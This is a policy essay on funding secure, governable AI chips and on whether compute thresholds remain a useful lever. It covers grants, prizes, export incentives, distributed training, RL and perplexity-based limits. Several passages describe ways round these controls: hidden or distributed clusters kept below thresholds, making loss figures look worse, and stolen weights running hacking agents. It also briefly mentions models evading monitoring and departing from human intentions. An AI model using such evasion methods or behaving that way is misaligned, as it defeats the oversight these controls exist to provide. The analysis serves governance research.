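Location checks on exported chips can begin with technology that already exists. Other security features still need years of development, including enclosures that protect an AI chip from its owner and usage records that a rival government would trust. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to study stronger features, but someone would still have to pay to design, build and test them.

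### Why chipmakers may spend too little

Chipmakers develop the security that their customers will pay for. AI developers will pay for protection against ordinary theft because they bear the loss themselves. The *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, points out that developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars training models whose weights are simple files that a thief could reuse. It adds that AI companies are hiring people to work on hardware security.

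Protection against a foreign intelligence service costs more, and much of the benefit goes to people who never buy a chip. If a hostile state stole a model and used it for cyberattacks, the theft would hurt the victims of those attacks as well as the developer. A feature that lets a regulator or a foreign government check how a chip was used does even less for the buyer, who might prefer a chip without it.

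Suppose an enclosure adds $300 to the cost of making a chip. The buyer would pay an extra $100 for it, and it is worth $500 to everyone else. Each enclosure would leave society $300 better off, but the chipmaker would lose $200 on it. The chipmaker therefore has no reason to offer one, which economists call a market failure.

Competition adds to the problem. The Institute for Progress (2025) argued in its advice to the White House on AI policy that a developer that pays for strong security can fall behind its rivals. A company that funds research also pays for all its failed designs, while competitors can learn from the one that works. A government can publish the results for every chipmaker to use, which would also help with verification because foreign engineers could inspect the design.

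### Can the chip companies pay?

Nvidia, which the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) calls the world's most valuable company, can afford to hire security engineers without a grant. It already sells chips with secure boot and confidential computing because customers want them. Public money for the same features might only replace what Nvidia would have spent anyway.

The usual explanations for weak chip security also don't fit Nvidia well. DARPA (2020), the US military's advanced research agency, blamed limited expertise, high cost and complexity, and a lack of design tools. Those are serious obstacles for a small firm that makes chips for connected devices, but much less so for the few companies that design leading AI chips.

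But a company that can afford a security feature may still have no reason to pay for it. In the enclosure example, a rich company would lose the same $200 per chip as a poor one. If the law required the enclosure, every seller would have to include it, and none would lose customers to a cheaper, less secure rival. A mandate would therefore probably achieve more than a grant for a feature that is ready to use.

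Mandates are riskier for features that nobody has finished developing. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress considers a blanket requirement reasonable for ping-based location checks, but warns that requiring less mature features could force companies to adopt designs that slow their chips or cost too much. The case for public money is therefore strongest for unfinished work that many companies could share, such as designing enclosures, trying to break them and agreeing on standards.

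### Research grants

A grant pays for people and prototypes before anyone knows whether an idea will work. CNAS expected chip companies to do most of the development themselves, because the features have to go into their products. It thought university and commercial laboratories could usefully work on parts the whole industry needs, including tamper-proof enclosures.

The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* (2025) describes a grant for hardware similar to the guarantee processor proposed for AI governance. The $4.8 million project, GUARD, combines a commercial Nvidia GPU with a separate "root of security", which checks that the environment is safe before it lets the GPU process critical information. The defence contractor Northrop Grumman leads the work, and the University of Maryland looks for vulnerabilities.

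GUARD protects a military user's chip from an enemy, whereas a guarantee processor has to protect its records from the chip's owner. The engineering overlaps because an enemy who captures a device can open it up, as a dishonest owner could. However, GUARD is for small devices in the field, so its designers don't have to cool a rack of data-centre chips.

The main weakness of grants is that nobody has to use the results. GUARD's team expects to build a prototype that works in realistic conditions, which is level 5 on the nine-level scale US agencies use to rate new technology. A company would then have to turn the prototype into a product, and would do so only if customers or the law demanded it.

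### Prizes and paid attacks

Under the America COMPETES Act of 2010, US agencies can offer cash prizes for solving a stated problem. The Institute for Progress recommended a prize for enclosures that resist or respond to tampering without significantly slowing a high-end GPU. It suggested that DARPA or the Defense Department's Microelectronics Commons run the contest and ask industry to share the cost.

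With a prize, the government pays only if someone succeeds, but entrants have to finance their own work. Destroying 20 H100s in tests would cost $680,000 at the chip's release price, more than many university laboratories could risk. An agency could solve this by giving promising entrants a small grant or some used chips.

It is also hard to pick a winner, because an enclosure that survives every attack in the contest may still fail against a national laboratory. The organisers therefore need to fund good attackers as well as good designs. CNAS proposed a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of today's AI chips, along with regular bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws.

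Longview Philanthropy was open to funding dedicated teams of attackers, competitions for vetted teams, or contests that anyone could enter. It was particularly interested in hardware flaws that no software update can repair. Vetted teams with plenty of time and equipment would give the most informative results, because an enclosure may be insecure even if hobbyists have failed to open it.

Someone who discovers how to copy the keys from an H100 could report it for a bounty or sell the method to a smuggler. A bounty of $100,000 might not be enough to compete with a smuggler's offer, given that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases. Paying a team in advance reduces the temptation to sell, since the team earns its fee whether or not it finds anything.

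### Standards and test sites

Without a common standard, two companies can call their chips tamper-resistant and mean different things. CNAS wanted the White House to set up a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards, to get governance features into all export-controlled AI chips. NIST would also publish working examples that companies could copy.

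The Institute for Progress recommended, more narrowly, that NIST collect existing security standards and fill the gaps for AI chips. One such standard, FIPS 140-3, covers devices that protect cryptographic keys, but those devices run much cooler than AI chips. The institute also wanted the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a publicly subsidised research consortium, to make relevant patents and designs widely available.

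The Institute for Progress proposed that the Defense Department build a pilot AI cluster able to withstand routine attacks by the most capable state hackers. In March 2025, the institute said that no AI training data centre had reached that level of security. The pilot would mainly test protection against theft, but researchers could also use it to test whether power meters, sealed enclosures and attestation work together.

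Companies can ignore standards unless a law or a large customer requires compliance. Writing standards can also be slow, and it requires experienced staff. According to rebuilding.tech's *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center*, NIST dismissed two-thirds of the people who oversaw its research programmes under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking.

### Government purchasing

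A government that buys AI chips can refuse to buy insecure ones. It can also make an *advance market commitment*, a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if someone develops it to a set specification. Governments have used such promises to encourage vaccine development.

The UK has made a purchase commitment for AI hardware. Its June 2026 plan includes £150 million for novel, high-performance inference chips, as part of a £750 million public supercomputer. The government also says its purchasing can set expectations for security. A future commitment could require chips that sign records of their use, which would give a chipmaker at least one customer for a feature that private buyers don't value.

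A £150 million order would give Nvidia little reason to redesign a product. At the H100's release price, it would buy roughly 6,000 chips, while the Colossus 2 site alone has the equivalent of 1.5 million. A start-up looking for its first large sale might redesign its chips to win the order, but they may never make up much of the world's supply.

Governments can also ask for security in exchange for other kinds of help. The Institute for Progress proposed special zones where companies could build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts with faster permits and financing for power plants. In return, the companies would have to protect their models against foreign states. This would reach much larger chip buyers than a public supercomputer does, but only at new American sites.

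### Export permission as a reward

Export controls cost chipmakers a lot of sales, so permission to export is valuable to them. CNAS proposed *advance export market commitments*, under which the Commerce Department would promise a company easier access to foreign markets if it built specified security features. Commerce could agree, for example, not to extend controls to new countries.

The rebuilding.tech proposal works out a version in detail. It starts from an exception in the export rules of January 2025 that let a single firm in many countries import up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. In places where Burga suspected smuggling or trusted buyers less, including Malaysia, Singapore and India, the scheme would work as follows:

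1. BIS cuts the yearly limit for ordinary chips from 1,700 to 200 per firm.
2. A chipmaker applies for a "High Security" certificate for a model of chip. It has to show that the chip can prove it has not moved to a forbidden country, or that it becomes much less useful for forbidden work. The protection must also be costly to defeat.
3. If BIS approves, each firm can import up to 1,700 chips of that model.
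4. The exporter reports any evidence that someone has defeated the protection, and BIS can withdraw the certificate.

Burga valued 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. At that price, the certificate would allow up to $37.5 million of extra sales to each foreign firm every year. With 40 such customers, the extra sales could reach $1.5 billion a year, far more than any research grant discussed here.

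The lower limit would also make smuggling more conspicuous, because smugglers would need many more new companies to order the chips. The Institute for Progress calculated that smugglers could import 100,000 H100s by setting up about 60 shell companies that each bought the maximum. With a limit of 200, they would need 500 companies. Burga estimates that a shell company costs as little as a few thousand dollars, so the extra companies would not cost them much.

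BIS set a precedent in 2016 when it exempted sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypted the data to a strict standard. According to rebuilding.tech, all the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet that standard. But encryption was already a mature technology, so the example is better evidence that companies will adopt an existing feature in return for market access than that they will invent a new one.

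CNAS included easier licences for lower-risk Chinese customers among the possible rewards, but Burga would offer nothing to China or Russia, because a state could probably defeat the protection. Burga's scheme also does less damage if the features fail, since it tightens the rules for ordinary chips and keeps the old limit for certified ones. Under the CNAS version, a failure could leave more chips than before with users the rules are meant to exclude.

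Conditional permission works only while the underlying controls last. If Commerce relaxes them for everyone, as it did when it decided to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, adding a security feature gains a chip company nothing extra. Chip companies plan new designs years ahead and may not trust a promise that the next administration could cancel. A commitment written into law would be more convincing.

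The scheme would cost the treasury little, but BIS would need engineers who can judge whether a chip is secure. Burga proposes that BIS require companies to prove their chips are secure, for instance by hiring independent testers to attack them, and borrow experts from the Defense Department and NIST. A company that pays its own testers may choose lenient ones, so BIS should at least approve the choice.

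### What governments and donors have spent

Most of the public money identified here is for hardware security in general. DARPA's Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon programme, which develops tools that add protection while engineers design a chip, was expected to receive $75 million over four years, Defense Daily reported. Five projects on the Defense Department's list are mainly about security, and together they are worth about $17 million. Besides GUARD, they include $7.8 million for a hardened processor and $600,000 for a printable ink that destroys electronics to stop tampering.

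Much larger sums go towards faster or more efficient chips. NIST has announced CHIPS Act research awards of up to $300 million for optical connections, $245 million for AI memory and $140 million for packaging. In a 2023 letter, former security officials and technologists had asked the government to set minimum security standards for chips and spend part of the CHIPS Act money on research (Business Wire, *National Security Professionals & Technologists Call on White House’s CHIPS Council*).

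Two newer American programmes might support relevant work. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced a joint programme with the National Science Foundation on AI problems that matter for national security but lack immediate commercial uses. DARPA's *Bordeaux* (2026) sought proposals for three years of research on cybersecurity, AI models and AI hardware. By June 5, DARPA had suspended that call to resolve a "system discrepancy", according to G2Xchange (2026). Bordeaux is also top secret, so even successful research could do little to reassure a foreign government.

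Britain's June 2026 plan provides £18 million for a Hardware Security R&D Programme, less than 2% of the plan's £1.1 billion in public and private investment. The programme's subjects include memory security, for which the UK has developed CHERI, a technology that builds protection against whole classes of software attack into the processor. CHERI would make AI hardware harder to hack but would not by itself let a verifier see what the hardware had done.

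The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research, has come closer to AI governance. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), which describes an early version of the FlexHEG guarantee processor, was written by four people, two of whom worked at ARIA. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) offers money from a current £49.8 million programme, mainly about software, to help AI agents deal securely with one another. Tamper-resistant hardware is one topic in a part of the programme where ARIA expects to fund a single research centre, at £2 million to £3 million, and perhaps some smaller projects.

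ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* also lists a grant called "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification", in a series that starts at up to £500,000 per project. The series explores mathematical ways to verify and control AI systems, which may have little to do with proving how a chip was used. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes the UK AI Security Institute's £5 million fund for research on threats such as AI misuse. The institute awards separate grants for AI alignment.

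Private donors have paid for chips that could verify AI agreements. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) recommended $4.1 million in grants. Of this, $2.7 million came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and $1 million from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. The two largest recipients were the companies Earendil and Amodo Design. TamperSec received $461,000. Longview expected to award another $2 million to $10 million.

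| Funder and programme | Amount | Main purpose | Meant for AI governance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, secure chip design | $75 million over four years | Automatic security tools for chip designers | No |
| US Department of Defense, five projects | About $17 million | Secure military electronics | No |
| UK government, hardware security | £18 million | Memory security and safer AI hardware | No |
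| ARIA, Scaling Trust | £49.8 million | Secure dealings between AI agents | Only a small part is relevant |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $4.1 million | FlexHEG research | Yes |
| Longview Philanthropy | $2–10 million expected | Verification features, enclosures and attacks on them | Yes |

The only programmes in the table devoted to AI governance depend on private donors. The table leaves out the European Union and secret budgets, and US officials have struggled to catalogue federal microelectronics research, according to rebuilding.tech. Public spending on chips for AI governance may therefore be higher than the table shows, but the known amounts are very small compared with the hundreds of millions going into faster AI hardware.

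### What a larger programme might cost

The main proposals don't specify how much governments should spend on chip-security research. CNAS and the Institute for Progress name agencies and instruments but give no budget. For enforcement, the institute supports an extra $32 million that BIS had requested for 2025. The CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities* also supports a public-private foundation to help BIS, but doesn't give an amount. The closest figure for research comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who used their expert survey to recommend more than $10 million over two to five years for confidential computing.

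Consider a programme of $50 million whose results go into 5 million chips, about a quarter of the AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted worldwide:

$50,000,000 ÷ 5,000,000 chips = $10 per chip

A cost of about $10 per chip is 0.03% of the H100's release price of $34,000. If only 500,000 chips used the results, the cost would rise to $100 per chip, still only 0.3% of the price. If no company adopted them, the $50 million would be wasted, so adoption matters much more than the size of the budget.

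The manufacturer would have further costs, because its engineers would have to fit the feature into a new design, test it and perhaps add parts to every chip. A redesign that cost $500 million would add $100 to each of the 5 million chips. Petrie and Aarne guessed that data-centre owners would normally accept an increase of 1% to 2%, which is $340 to $680 for an H100, or $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion for 5 million chips.

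A security feature that slows chips also costs their owners money. If each chip lost 2% of its speed, the owners of 5 million chips would lose the computing power of 100,000 chips. Replacing that power at the H100's price would cost $3.4 billion, not counting electricity.

Governments could easily afford research on security features for AI chips, but paying to install them would mean a subsidy of billions of dollars to some of the world's richest companies. It would make more sense for governments to fund shared designs and independent attempts to break them, and for laws or export rules to give chipmakers and their customers a reason to pay for installation.

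A government could spend the research money in stages. It could start with $5 million for several enclosure designs and $5 million for teams hired to break into them. If the teams could open every enclosure cheaply without leaving a trace, the other $40 million would be better spent on inspectors, power meters or a different design.

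## Whether computing power will remain a useful target

Secure chips will take years to develop and longer to spread, so anyone who funds them is assuming that governing compute will still make sense in the 2030s. Several trends could prove that assumption wrong. Each year developers need less compute for a given result, and they do more of their computing after the initial training run. They may also learn to train models across many small sites, and China is building its own chips. A separate worry is that an effective monitoring system would give too much power to whoever runs it.

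### Cheaper answers and cheaper training

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate varies widely between tasks. On a PhD-level science test, the cost of scoring 75% fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly drops of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold for two mathematics tests.

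These figures are for running a finished model, not for training one. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the largest savings have been in inference, and that being able to run someone else's model cheaply does not give a country the ability to train its own. The cost of running a model can fall while training compute stays the same. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 170 trillion tokens takes 10^26 FLOP, as does training one with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, but the smaller model needs only a tenth of the computation for each token it generates.

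Training efficiency is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Capabilities index* describes a statistical method that estimates how much of frontier models' gains came from more training compute and how much came from better software. The method needs training compute figures, which developers often keep secret.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls at a steady rate, a fixed threshold keeps covering that capability for

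years = log(compute needed at first ÷ threshold) ÷ log(yearly rate of decline)

Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The table shows how soon a developer could match Grok 4 without crossing each threshold. The yearly rates are assumptions, and the last one assumes that training a model gets cheaper as fast as getting answers from one does.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Threshold of 10^26 (California, New York) | Threshold of 10^25 (EU) |
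|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 5-fold | 1.0 year | 2.4 years |
| 13-fold | 0.6 years | 1.5 years |

The same trend helps anyone with a hidden cluster. A site with 5,000 H100s, which Scher and Thiergart thought a government could conceal, can perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, then in about 19 months the site will be able to train a model in 100 days that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

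Defenders of compute governance reply that better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips, so the most capable models should still come from the largest clusters. Monitoring those clusters would give governments early warning of abilities that will later become common. The warning may be short, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A year is enough time to repair a lot of vulnerable software, but it is of little use against a danger that preparation can't reduce.

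### Frontier models below the threshold

This reply assumes that frontier models take far more compute than the thresholds. A disclosure from Anthropic in December 2026 calls this into question. Counting training after the original run, most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Some plans would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. That assumption fails if small clusters are enough.

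Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" means Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Even so, a rule that applied only to models above 10^26 FLOP would have missed most of Anthropic's releases in 2026. Extrapolating from the largest runs suggests more than 10^27 FLOP for 2026, but the disclosure shows that this method can greatly overstate what a typical frontier model needs.

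Anthropic's total use of compute is still very large. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. That sum would buy about 290,000 H100s at their release price, ten times as many as a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs. Most of the money must therefore go to other uses, such as experiments and serving customers. This is a reason to base rules on how much compute a company controls rather than on the size of one training run. Such rules don't help against someone who copies the methods a company develops and needs only a small cluster to use them.

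### Training spread over distant sites

Ansari lists distributed training among the main threats to compute governance. Suppose a developer wants to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 100 days using six sites with 5,000 H100s each. If the model has 500 billion parameters, each site would send a terabyte of corrections at every exchange. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a site would need 13 minutes to send its corrections and another 13 to receive the combined result. If the sites worked alone for three hours between exchanges, these transfers would take up about 13% of their time.

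Each site would have a twentieth of the computing power that triggered a report under Executive Order 14110, and the links between them would be too slow for the sites to count as one cluster. Outside classifiers would also be less reliable, because their accuracy falls when a developer divides training among cloud providers, as Ansari notes.

The weak point of this plan is that the six copies of the model train separately for three hours between exchanges. They diverge during that time, so the run may need more compute to reach the same quality. If it needed twice as much, the developer would have to find 12 sites or wait twice as long.

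A developer that spreads training across many sites still has to obtain all 30,000 chips, and a registry that tracks chips from the factory would show that they were missing wherever they went. More sites also require more staff, power contracts and deliveries. If each site independently had a 10% chance of exposure, investigators would have a 47% chance of finding at least one site if there were six, and a 72% chance if there were 12. Distributed training is therefore a serious problem for satellite searches and cluster thresholds, but a smaller one for chip tracking.

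### Reinforcement learning and inference

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for good results on tasks such as writing code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's pretraining results barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from models that reason before they answer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, around the time these methods spread.

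This shift makes training harder to recognise. In RL, a model generates many attempts at a task, and the developer scores them and uses the scores to adjust the model's parameters. Generating the attempts is inference, so chips doing it won't show the regular power pattern that detectors look for. The work also requires less communication between groups of chips, which makes limits on networking less effective. Even Nick Marsh's plan to convert data centres to run only approved models wouldn't fully prevent hidden training, because an approved model could write millions of solutions to hard problems, and a small undeclared site could train a new model on the best of them.

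A cluster threshold in FLOP/s would also miss some of the improvement in inference hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because running agents depends on memory and on communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

But RL and inference still need chips, and a cumulative threshold can count the compute that RL uses. Inference also gives governments a separate reason to monitor clusters, since compute limits how many copies of a model can work at once. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, so generating one token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP. An H100 at 10% utilisation could generate 500 tokens a second, enough for ten agents at 50 tokens a second each. Colossus 2 could then run about 15 million agents, and a hidden site with 5,000 H100s could run 50,000. Someone who stole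 the model could therefore run far fewer agents than its owner. But 50,000 agents hacking around the clock could still do a lot of damage, so monitoring large clusters can't replace protecting the model's weights.

### Chips made outside American control

Huawei made about 6% of the AI chips of 2025, and its large campus at Horinger has less than a tenth of the capacity of the leading American site. Gomes cites figures from 2025 that put about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China. Shipments of American-designed chips also continue to grow quickly. By Epoch AI's estimate, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is almost three times the capacity of all the Ascend 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, China is also 2.7 times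 as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

Ansari argues that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes hardware controls practical is ending. If Huawei's output doubled each year relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from 6% in 2025 to about a third in 2028. Secure chips, however, would not be common until at least mid-2032 if companies began work on them in December 2026.

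American export controls will become less effective as buyers gain alternatives to American chips. An agreement with China would be less affected, because it would need Chinese cooperation in any case and could cover Huawei's chips along with Nvidia's. Inspectors can count Ascend chips as easily as H100s, and a power meter works with either, though its detector would need testing on Chinese hardware. Governments that want an agreement should therefore favour methods that don't depend on who designed the chip. The hardest case is a large Chinese supply without an agreement, because American regulators could then see only part of the world's compute.

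### Power and privacy

A government with a complete record of who uses large amounts of compute could investigate a political opponent's company, favour a friendly one or pass trade secrets to its own industry. If it also controlled off-switches, it could halt other people's work. Large developers could use the rules to burden smaller rivals. Other countries have reason to fear dependence on the United States or China. A study that Gomes cites found that only 30 countries had public cloud regions with GPUs, and that China and the United States together had 49 of these regions, compared with 52 in the rest of the world.

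The privacy problem will get worse as AI becomes more efficient. If regulators lowered a threshold of 10^26 FLOP each year to match a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed, after five years it would be about 4 × 10^23, which 120 H100s could reach in 100 days. Those chips fit in 15 servers, so the rule would cover many universities and ordinary businesses. Some misuse requires even less compute. Researchers cited by Gomes removed a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. To detect that kind of misuse by monitoring compute, a government would have to watch nearly every computer.

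The safeguards that Heim and colleagues proposed, such as excluding small-scale computing and allowing appeals to the courts, address part of this problem. Writing a minimum threshold into the law would strengthen the exclusion for small-scale computing. Regulators could lower the threshold to that minimum as algorithms improved, but would then have to ask the legislature to reduce the minimum or use other methods. Legislators would have to accept that the rule would eventually not cover some dangerous models.

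Gomes adds that restrictions can reduce what governments see, because users who lose access may turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or models they can run at home. Subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more of these users visible to auditors. That is sensible for researchers and companies in poorer countries, whose main problem is a lack of chips, but it would not attract anyone who wants to avoid monitoring.

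### Limits based on how well models predict text

If compute is becoming a poorer guide to capability, regulators could measure something closer to capability itself. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The measure starts from the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next:

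loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss (lower is better) was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. This is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means that GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

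Under the proposal, developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on November 30 for limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards before each increase.

A limit based on perplexity has a clear advantage over one based on training compute because it still applies if a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes an employee of the evaluator METR who considered perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

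Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the fullest account of these drawbacks in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from RL. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Kaplan used. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than the reasoning model o3, but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

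Kaplan also argued that developers could, with little effort, make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but might miss subtler ones.

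The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more RL, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

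Larsen and colleagues raised a further problem, which would also affect a cap on compute. Developers would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit stopped them from using those algorithms at full scale. If someone stole the algorithms or broke the agreement, progress could jump. They still supported the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance, and wanted it to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well.

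| Measure | Reflects better pretraining algorithms? | Reflects RL? | Can outsiders estimate it without the developer's help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No | Yes, if the rule counts it | Sometimes, from chips, power and time |
| Pretraining loss | Yes | No | No |
| Capability after training | Yes | Yes | Only once they can use the model |

Rivals would find it hard to verify each other's loss figures. OpenAI and Anthropic each test their models on their own private code, so their figures aren't comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared test, but it would still need access to the unreleased model and a way to check that the developer had not presented a weaker one. A foreign government would first have to learn that the model existed, and for that it would still need to know who had enough chips to train one.
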